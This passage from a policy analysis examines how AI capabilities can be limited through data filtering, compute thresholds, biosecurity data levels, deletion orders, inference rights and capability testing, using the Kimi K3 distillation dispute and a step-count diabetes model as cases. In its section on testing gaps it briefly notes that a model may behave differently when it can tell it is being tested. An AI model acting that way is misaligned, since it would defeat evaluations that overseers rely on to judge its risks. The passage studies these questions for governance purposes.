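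Greater scale could make a withheld capability either harder or easier to acquire. The slowdown Rathi and Radford measured grew with scale, which suggests that a frontier model trained from scratch without medicine would be further behind the same model trained on unfiltered data than their small models were. But their largest model is tiny by current standards and can't reason at length. A model with trillions of parameters, trained by trial and error on hundreds of kinds of task, may be able to derive things that a small model could only have memorised. Their trend line would not show this, because none of their models could do it.

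Differences between the tests also make the medical filter look better. A model that scores 90.5 percent has little room to improve, so modest differences in ability are hard to see. If Moonshot had used a harder test, on which the uncut version solved half of the tasks, the cuts might have lowered its score by more than 9.5 points.

The obvious experiment is to pretrain two large models that differ only in whether the training text includes security material, then give both the same coding practice. This would be expensive because a lab would have to pay for two frontier pretraining runs instead of one, and one of the resulting models would be deliberately worse. It would be cheaper for developers to publish the same comparison that Moonshot made, as Maier suggests.

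### Copying the ability from another model

A developer who lacks the data for a capability, or has chosen to remove that data, can also use distillation, training the model on the answers of another model that already has the capability. A 2026 dispute over Moonshot brought distillation into international politics.

On 22 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of secretly distilling US models on a large scale. He named Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to train K3. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale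 distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Moonshot had denied the rumour the day before Kratsios spoke. The Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, as saying that K3's gains came from original work on the model's architecture. He said a new training method gets the benefit of 40 trillion tokens out of 20 trillion. According to the same report, OpenAI's Dean Ball, who was attacking K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. OpenAI's accusation two months later doesn't necessarily contradict him, since a company can distil a great deal even if most of its model's ability comes from something else.

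After Kratsios's post, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). But Anthropic had announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*), which would make the window about five weeks.

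Five weeks is too short to pretrain a model of K3's size on another company's answers, but it may be long enough to add some of those answers in the last stage of training, where a fairly small number of good examples can change how a model writes code or plans a task. Kratsios's accusation also covered US models in general, and Moonshot could have queried earlier ones for months. Xian's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but it does little to rebut the claim that Moonshot used Claude's answers at all. Anthropic can see which accounts query its models, so its records would be better evidence than release dates.

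Several researchers objected to the word "stealing", whatever the facts turn out to be. According to Shen, they argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output and that developers routinely train small models on the answers of large ones. Distillation may still breach the terms customers accept when they open an account, just as copying the hospital's diabetes model could breach its licence.

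Distillation may also pass on the teacher model's gaps. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 was much closer to those models on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have trained largely on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about attacking computers, so those answers would contain very little on that subject, and Anthropic's safeguards would in effect have filtered K3's training data.

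An experiment that Rathi and Radford cite supports the mechanism. Lee and colleagues (2025) took a model that had been trained to suppress a subject and distilled it into a new one. The new model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained only on harmless text.

The evidence that this happened to K3 is much weaker. A company that had done little security training of its own would show the same pattern of scores without copying anyone. The weakness lasted about three months, whatever its cause. Moonshot's own coding data and practice tasks raised the score on the company's hacking test from 33.3 to 90.5 percent in the next version, or to 81 percent after the cuts.

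## What can rules on data and computing power achieve?

An input rule depends on what goes into a model, such as a type of data or an amount of computation. Examples include HIPAA's limits on patient records and laws that apply only to models above a certain training size. Such rules can fail, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking ability, but they also have advantages.

The most obvious advantage of rules on data and computing power is that they can apply before a model exists. For example, a hospital needs a legal basis before it hands over records, so a regulator can stop a bad project at that stage. A rule based on testing can't apply until there is something to test, and if the developer has already published the model's weights by then, nobody can recall them.

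Input rules are also easier to check. An investigator can find out whether a diabetes model used hospital records by reading the contract and the hospital's access logs. Finding out which of the many models in use can infer diabetes would require testing each one on people with known diagnoses, and repeating the tests for each further disease.

Rules on data also protect the people the data describes. Employees can misuse a hospital's records, thieves can steal them, and a model can memorise fragments of them, whatever the model is for. If a developer trains on step counts instead of the records, those patients are safer, even though the developer still gets a diabetes model. Arbitrage therefore defeats an input rule only to the extent that the rule was meant to limit the capability.

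How well a rule on data or computing power can prevent an AI capability depends on how hard the restricted input is to replace. A developer without access to hospital records can collect data from volunteers wearing pedometers instead, so blocking the records makes a diabetes model more expensive to build but doesn't prevent it.

*Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) proposes a general scheme for regulating training data, modelled on bank supervision. A regulator would decide which categories of data a company may use, limit each category's share of the total, and cap the overall risk, scored on fairness, privacy, documentation and reliability. Within those limits, the company could build any model it liked. Step counts from customers who had agreed to share them might well score as low-risk, even though a model could infer a good deal about their health from them.

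### Restricting the most dangerous biological data

Input rules are more likely to work in biology, because useful measurements of dangerous viruses require skilled people and expensive laboratories. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling such data at its source. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed safety rules for genetic engineering.

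Their proposal responds to a weakness in voluntary filtering. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but the sequences stayed public. Some members of Bloomfield's group fine-tuned the model on part of the excluded data, and it became better at predicting other human viruses that it had not been trained on. Filtering by one developer does little to stop a person who can download both the model and the data.

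The framework has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), numbered 0 to 4. A dataset's level depends on what a model would probably learn from it and how much that ability could contribute to a pandemic, so two datasets about the same virus can belong to different levels. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Access then becomes harder with each level:

| Level | Who could use the data |
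|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Users of a managed service that logs access and limits bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Users with verified identities and a physical security key |
| BDL-3 | Users with approval for a specific purpose, working in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Users who pass screening beforehand, working in a secure environment under closer monitoring |

The secure environments would work much like those planned for the European Health Data Space, with researchers taking out only results that pass a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking out the weights of models they train there. This goes further than HIPAA, which generally does not restrict a trained model that contains no identifiable patient information.

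The rules would cover only newly created data, so they would do nothing about dangerous data already on the open web. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, part of the argument for acting now is that nobody can recall such data once it is there.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to bind all scientists. Many US research safety rules bind only institutions that take government money, which leaves out much of the private sector, as HIPAA leaves out app companies. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the definitions, and scientists would be guaranteed decisions by a deadline and could appeal them. If Congress is slow, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, could start by attaching conditions to its grants.

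The researchers also warn that other leading countries need similar rules "to avoid regulatory arbitrage", because open data crosses borders easily. In the short term, the US could do a lot alone. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses the importance of US leadership, given that American laboratories generate most of the data in the upper levels.

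The framework assumes that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. Bloomfield and colleagues think this is likely because living things are complicated, so a virus's genetic sequence alone doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. But they acknowledge that some models already make relevant predictions from sequences without laboratory measurements, and that the framework "would require revision" if models generalise well enough from large volumes of limited data. Developers could then use sequences to predict how viruses behave, much as step counts can be used to predict diabetes, and restricting laboratory measurements would achieve much less. The results from filtering text don't settle whether the assumption holds, because filtering worked far better for medical facts than for hacking skills.

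The early months of COVID-19 raise a practical objection. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments began an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The framework might have placed much of this work in its upper levels.

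Bloomfield and colleagues do propose lifting restrictions for pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be, and an expert panel would have had to decide with little evidence. The objection is strongest for the laboratory studies. The genome itself would probably have been BDL-1 data, which a researcher could have obtained by signing in.

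One solution would be to reverse the default, so that data on a newly discovered human virus stays open unless the panel restricts it. Vaccine developers would then not have to wait for the panel's decision. But anyone who wanted to misuse the data could also get it, at a time when few people had immunity.

### Counting computation

Rules for large general-purpose models mostly depend on another input, the amount of computation used in training. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

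Governments can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they use the computing power planned for its training to estimate how capable and risky it will be. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), thresholds on computing power can trigger an audit before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls computing power an indirect but objective measure of risk. It is also a practical measure, since a developer planning a large training run must know roughly how many chips it needs.

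The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report with each new model above this threshold, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

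President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, based its reporting thresholds on both training data and computation. Developers had to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Varying the threshold by subject makes sense because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one.

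The effect of a rule on computing power depends partly on whether it counts computation spent generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. The preamble to the EU Act counts this computation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. It does not mention generating data, so a developer could argue that this computation doesn't count.

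Even the EU's approach may capture little of the benefit a model gets from data generated by a much larger model. If the larger model uses a trillion of its parameters to produce each token, at about two operations per parameter, generating ten billion tokens of answers takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth of the EU threshold. Training the larger model could have taken thousands of times more computation, and neither law clearly adds that to the total for the model trained on the answers. The RAISE Act, a bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025, tried to address this by also covering some models distilled from a frontier model.

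Efficiency is a larger problem for the thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold. SB 53 may therefore still cover the strongest Claude models but miss many that are nearly as capable.

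Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, because of it. Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

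Researchers have tried to measure how quickly efficiency improves. Epoch AI, a research organisation, places models on a common scale of capability and estimates how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the computation needed for a given capability after t years is:

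C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

If the computing power needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the EU threshold. A tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years, so lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ would offset only about 15 months of progress. The sixfold figure is an average for models near the frontier, and the computing power needed for a particular ability, such as hacking, could fall faster or more slowly.

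A fixed threshold therefore needs regular revision. The European Commission can change the EU's number without a new law, though the Act has no formula for doing so. It isn't obvious whether the number should rise or fall. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶, the level Anthropic now considers too high for California. A higher threshold spares developers whose models have become ordinary, but a model that can help someone do a specific dangerous thing doesn't become safer because others have overtaken it.

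Developers can also shift computation to a stage that the law doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that none creates any duty based on inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A model that reasons at length or tries a problem many times can make up for a smaller training run. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations but might take only 10²⁴ with enough inference.

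In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, to help set shared limits on the pace of development. Kaplan thinks the measure is useful but objects to relying on it alone. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own risks.

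Regulators also have to rely on developers to report accurately how much computation they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported computation is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

Compute thresholds can't limit health proxies, because the models are far too small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For StepFM, with 3.4 million parameters and 141 million step readings, one pass through the data takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations if every reading counts as a token. Even a thousand passes would use about one three-millionth of the EU threshold.

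### Can anyone tell what a model was trained on?

A rule about training data works only if someone can find out what data was used. Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on asking developers to publish that information.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and developers of older models have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, and state whether they used customers' data or synthetic data. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope instead of technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

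California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no size threshold. Developers must describe their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own.

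These disclosures can help a newspaper or regulator notice that a developer used a particular source. A patient can't learn from them whether a model was trained on her records, and nobody routinely checks them against the actual data. They also mostly don't cover models that estimate illness from step counts. A small classifier that outputs a risk score is not a general-purpose model and probably isn't generative AI under California's definition. The EU Act has separate documentation duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, but a wellness product that avoids medical claims usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

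Suppose the walking-app company had to publish a summary anyway. It could write, accurately and completely, that it used step counts from consenting customers and health questionnaires from paid volunteers. A customer reading this might still not realise that the model estimates her risk of diabetes.

Outsiders can try to detect whether a finished model was trained on a particular record by using a membership inference test, which checks whether the model is more confident on that record than on similar records outside its training data. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, cite research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule out a record's use. One reason is that a model may do well on a record because it learned from many others like it.

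Akgül and colleagues propose that the developer commit to its data before training by computing a short cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which would no longer match if anyone changed the data. For each training step, the developer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. Software combines these into one proof that the released model came from a known starting model and the declared data and training method. The proof can also show that the data met quotas, such as a maximum share from one source.

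In the experiments, each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so proving a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours if the proofs were generated one after another. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone could check it in under a fifth of a second. The models lost little quality.

The method covers only a light form of fine-tuning that changes a small part of a public model. Pretraining a large model takes far more computation, and a proof about fine-tuning does not show what the starting model had already learned. If Moonshot had proved that Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training contained no security material, the proof would not have covered the hacking ability already in K3.

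Such a proof also can't show where the data came from, because it only connects a model to a file. A developer could copy hospital records into a dataset labelled as volunteers' data, and the proof would still be valid. The developer could also have another model generate invented patients from the records and call the result synthetic data. Someone would still need to inspect the original sources, with signed records from whoever collected the data. If people can use a model only through a website, someone must also check that the company is running the model the proof covers.

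A regulator may still find proofs useful in a narrower role. For example, a hospital that licenses records for a single project may want evidence that the developer used only the approved files for fine-tuning, and a contract could already require that evidence. But if the developer has avoided the hospital altogether, even a perfect proof would only confirm that it had used proxy data.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

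When a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, deleting the data does not remove what the model learned. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to delete the models too, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

The leading health example is Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children and teenagers from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Children as young as eight used it to record their food, exercise and weight. US law requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. According to the government's complaint, Kurbo let younger children sign up without that consent if they claimed to be at least 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 and kept their accounts.

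WW settled in March 2022. It paid $1.5 million, about 0.1% of its annual revenue, and agreed to delete the data it had collected unlawfully and destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with that data. Destroying a model could cost a company far more than the penalty if its product was built around that model.

The FTC had used the remedy before, against Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and, in 2021, against Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In 2023 it obtained similar terms from the education platform Edmodo, Amazon's doorbell company Ring, and Rite Aid, and in 2024 from the security software company Avast, which had sold customers' browsing data. European regulators may have a comparable power. In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board said regulators could order a company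 to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

These orders are easiest to carry out when a company has a few small models and good records. A company that can't trace which data went into which model can't be sure what it must delete, and the FTC relies heavily on companies' own sworn statements. The phrase "in part" also makes the orders very severe for foundation models. Taken literally, it would require a company to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train because of a few thousand unlawful records among trillions of words. A regulator might hesitate to ask for that, and a court might refuse to order it.

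An order to delete a model may also fail to remove copies of it. If the company had published the weights before the order, other people would still have them. If a customer had distilled the model into a new one, whether the new one also had to be deleted would depend on the order's wording and on whether it bound the customer.

A deletion order corrects a violation in how a company obtained or used its data, so it does not apply to a model built lawfully on proxies. Suppose the walking-app company recruits 1,000 volunteers who agree in writing to let it train a diabetes classifier on their steps and diagnoses. There would be no violation to correct, even if the classifier were as accurate as one that another company built from stolen hospital records.

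The company may later break the law if it uses the model on a customer without the consent that states such as Washington require. A court could order the company to stop and to delete the customer's score. It would have less reason to order the company to destroy a model that was trained lawfully, and the company could keep using the model in states without such a law. The case for destroying the model would be stronger if the company had also pretrained it on customers' step counts and a court decided that those were health data.

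Deletion orders may even encourage arbitrage. They make it riskier to train on questionable medical data, because a company could lose its whole model, but they don't change the risk of using lawful proxies such as step counts. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a developer to use step counts. That protects the patients whose records the developer would otherwise have used, but does nothing for customers whose health it estimates from their steps.

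## What would rules on capabilities, inferences and uses require?

A developer that builds a diabetes model from volunteers' step counts breaks no rule about where data may come from. A rule that covers this developer has to depend on something later, such as what the model can do, what it estimates about a customer, or what an insurer does with the estimate. Several legal scholars have proposed such rules, usually after concluding that the law can't keep separating protected from unprotected data once a model can infer the protected data from the unprotected.

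### Do lists of sensitive data still make sense?

Many privacy laws give extra protection to listed types of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls this approach a dead end, partly because nobody has a coherent theory of what belongs on the lists. The bigger problem is that companies can infer sensitive facts from other data. A list that covers only data that directly record sensitive facts doesn't prevent this, but a list that also covers any data from which someone could infer those facts would include nearly all personal data, and most organisations would already be breaking the law.

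Solove concludes that nobody can tell how much protection data need from the data alone, and that the law should be based on harm and risk instead. A week of step counts is harmless when an app uses it to congratulate someone on a long walk, but much less so when a life insurer uses it to set her premium. A law that protects only listed types of data has to treat both uses alike.

A company can consult a list before anyone gets hurt, and that advantage is hard to replace. An app developer can quickly check whether "diagnosis" is on the list. Deciding whether a use is harmful takes judgement, and the company would make that judgement first, with a financial interest in finding no harm. American courts have also been reluctant to recognise privacy harms, as the patient who sued over the University of Chicago's records found. Solove's approach needs somebody to define harm in advance, and the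 definition might well become another list, of uses.

A list can also be worth having even if it misses proxies. A diagnosis in a hospital record is usually right, while StepFM's estimate only ranks people by risk, which is some reason to protect the record more strictly. Washington's health data law is a compromise between the two positions. It keeps health data as a category but covers ordinary data only once a company uses them to infer someone's health, so the state has to find out when a company has made that inference.

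### A right to reasonable inferences

European law already treats inferences as personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that it treats them as "economy class" personal data, over which people have weaker rights than over the data they provide themselves. The Court of Justice has mostly limited data protection law to what goes into a decision. In *Nowak*, an exam candidate could use the law to check that the examiner had his complete script, but not to challenge the marking.

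The GDPR lets people contest some fully automated decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt think this right could become useless in practice, because a challenge succeeds only if the decision broke some standard, and most areas have no standard for a good inference.

Their remedy applies to "high-risk" inferences. An inference would qualify if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or if nobody can easily verify it and a company uses it for an important decision. Before drawing such inferences at scale, the company would have to justify three things:

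- why these data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The walking app's company might pass the reliability test with a good validation study but still fail on relevance, since an app that encourages walking doesn't need to know who has diabetes. If the company sold the score to an insurer, the insurer would need its own justification, because the right would also cover inferences a company buys.

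People could also challenge an inference afterwards. If a company wrongly records that Jessie owns a home, Jessie can prove otherwise and the company will probably correct the record, since accuracy suits both sides. If the company predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, Jade can only try to persuade it with more information. Wachter and Mittelstadt would leave the decision with the company, so it could listen and change nothing.

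Germany's data protection law included a version of such rules from 2010. It required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. They could not base a prediction on a person's address alone, and had to tell the person if they used the address. That provision is no longer in force.

One weakness is that the company writes its own justification. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that companies shouldn't judge proportionality in isolation, but they leave open who else would judge it. A right to challenge an inference also helps only people who know that the inference exists. Better accuracy can harm the person concerned, because a reliable diabetes score does more damage in an insurer's hands than a random one. Protection therefore depends mostly on the tests of acceptability and relevance, on which a regulator and a company are most likely to disagree.

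Philosophers also disagree about whether inferences can invade privacy at all. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses whether someone who gives up her right to privacy over some information also gives it up over whatever others infer from it. If she does, a customer who shares her step counts has no further privacy complaint when the company works out that she is ill. But using a pedometer is weak evidence that she gave up that much privacy, especially if she had no idea what step counts could reveal.

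### Limit the collection, the algorithm or the use?

Marks sets out several points at which a law could intervene in health profiling.

A law could limit collection of the digital traces that models learn from. Marks rejects a complete ban, partly because platforms need to scan posts to remove images of child abuse, and suggests limits in settings where people expect confidentiality, such as crisis helplines, doctors' offices and private messages. Such limits would do little about inferences from fitness data, because a law that stopped a walking app from collecting steps would also end the app.

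A law could instead regulate the algorithms by requiring a licence to train or deploy any model that infers illness. An applicant would state the model's purpose, describe its risks and benefits, and submit it for standard tests of safety and privacy. Users' consent would not remove the need for a licence. Marks also wants the FDA to rely less on what makers say their products are for, but the agency's 2026 wellness guidance took nearly the opposite approach.

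Licensing is the only option here that regulates the capability directly, but it is hard to say what would need a licence. A simple regression did almost as well as StepFM, and a student could fit one on a laptop using public survey data. A licensing rule limited to large models would miss that regression, while a rule for every statistical model of health would cover much of epidemiology.

The remaining option is to control what companies do with an inference once they have it. Rules might allow public health monitoring, for instance, but ban advertising and social credit scoring. Marks also considers a duty of loyalty, like a doctor's or lawyer's, which would forbid companies to use inferences against the people they are about, but notes that advertisers could claim more relevant adverts serve people's interests. A flat ban on particular uses avoids this argument, but somebody has to detect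 violations, which can happen inside a company's own systems.

### How discrimination and insurance law handle proxies

Courts dealt with proxies long before machine learning was widely used. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for certain jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants and had little to do with job performance. The US Supreme Court held that they were unlawful even without proof that the company meant to discriminate. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a court compares outcomes between groups and asks whether the employer has a good enough reason for the difference, without having to decide whether a diploma is "racial data".

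This approach has lost some federal support. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, though workers can still sue.

Colorado applies a similar idea to insurers' algorithms. Under its 2021 statute, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses data or a model that correlates with a protected trait, such as race, sex or disability, and this leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group defined by that trait. The outcome must also exceed the "reasonable correlation" with the insurer's underlying business, including its losses and costs.

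Suppose, with invented numbers, that a life insurer's model raises premiums for Black customers by 12 percent on average, and that their expected claims are 9 percent higher. The statute gives no formula, but it is aimed roughly at the 3-point difference. If premiums had risen by only 9 percent, the insurer would have a good defence, although Black customers would still pay more.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) implements the statute. It originally covered only life insurers, but since October 2025 it has also covered insurers that sell private car insurance or health plans. It applies to "external consumer data", which includes shopping habits, locations, data from connected devices, and any risk score that an insurer or an outside firm derives from such sources. A diabetes score derived from step counts fits this definition.

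An insurer using such a score must keep an up-to-date inventory of its data and models that describes each model's purpose and outputs. Its board must oversee the system. The insurer must also document its tests for unfair discrimination and give customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. It remains responsible for what its vendors supply, including a score it buys from them. The state can impose fines or suspend the insurer's licence.

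For health plans, Colorado's rule excludes a person's own medical records from its definition of external data. The rule covers data from a walking app, which HIPAA does not regulate, but not hospital records, which HIPAA does. Under the rule, an insurer that replaces medical records with a proxy gains nothing and takes on extra duties, which removes much of the incentive for arbitrage.

But it protects people from only one kind of harm. The statute names nine traits, including disability, but race is the only one for which the Colorado Division of Insurance requires a system to detect discrimination. A customer with diabetes who pays more because of an accurate score may have no grounds for complaint under the statute. Insurers also don't have to record customers' race, so one that hasn't would need to estimate it to check a model for proxy discrimination, perhaps using names and addresses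 as proxies.

Some older rules forbid particular uses of information. Under the Affordable Care Act, an insurer selling individual health plans can't charge a customer more because she has diabetes, regardless of how it learned of her condition. Life insurers generally can charge more for diabetes.

### Testing frontier models against danger thresholds

A capability rule for frontier models starts from a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that names such abilities and describes the protections a model needs once it has one, for example tighter security for its weights.

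Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to make a weapon, so developers rely on substitutes. The simplest is a multiple-choice exam. In a harder test, the model has to find a mistake in a laboratory procedure or write a working exploit for a software flaw. In an uplift trial, researchers compare novices who attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help against novices who attempt it with only the internet. Testers often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since refusals would hide its capabilities. People at the company then decide whether the results cross the threshold. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 after a judgement of this kind.

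California's SB 53 makes part of this compulsory. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

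The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Companies that sign must define risk levels by what a model can do, decide which levels are unacceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. With some exceptions, they must also bring in independent evaluators.

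These rules can catch a capability that input rules miss, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. But both regimes use computing power to decide which models to cover, so a dangerous model below the threshold may fall outside both.

### What the tests miss

A test can show that a model has a capability, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't find the right prompt or tool. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could use the missing biology once someone supplied it, so a test without a search tool would underrate models like these. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

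Tests can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, the probability of no success in 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Three hundred failures in a row are therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, but they can't show that it is zero. If the rate were 0.5 percent, 10,000 attempts after release would produce about 50 successes.

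Testing can also come too late. The UK's AI Security Institute published its assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights came out. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still respond to a late result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, but nobody can do that with published weights. Even a timely test covers only the model as it was that day, before users attached new tools to it or trained it further.

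Regulators depend heavily on the developer throughout, because it knows the model best, has the computing power to test it, and chooses most of the thresholds. A company can set a threshold too high, publish it, follow it and still comply with SB 53. Outside evaluators help, but they often have limited time and access, and they may want future work from the company. Publishing the tests in full would let others check them, though test questions about biological weapons could themselves be dangerous.

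### Mixing prohibited models into a permitted one

A company that can't change its data or hide a capability might still arrange its models to pass. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when a rule can be gamed this way.

They consider a regulator who sees only a system's behaviour, represented as a probability distribution P over possible test results. The rule divides these distributions into compliant and non-compliant ones. The regulator charges an entry fee C and offers licences instead of inspecting providers. A licence π lets a provider earn an amount that depends on its test results, up to a cap. The regulator wants non-compliant providers to expect no more than C from any licence, so that they stay out of the market, and compliant providers to expect more than C from at least one licence, so that they enter.

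Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can achieve both aims if and only if the set of prohibited distributions is closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its own boundary, and convex if any mixture of two prohibited distributions is also prohibited.

One half of the proof is short. Suppose a provider has two prohibited models, with distributions P₁ and P₂, and sends a share λ of queries to the first and the rest to the second. The expected value of any licence is then the weighted average of its values under the two models:

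E[π] = λ × E₁[π] + (1 − λ) × E₂[π] ≤ λC + (1 − λ)C = C

If neither prohibited model can earn more than the fee, a mixture of the two can't either. If the rule counts the mixture as compliant, the regulator has shut out a provider it wanted to admit. If the regulator changes the licences so that this provider can profit, at least one of the prohibited models can profit too. Conversely, when the prohibited set is closed and convex, there is always a licence that separates a given compliant provider from everything in the set.

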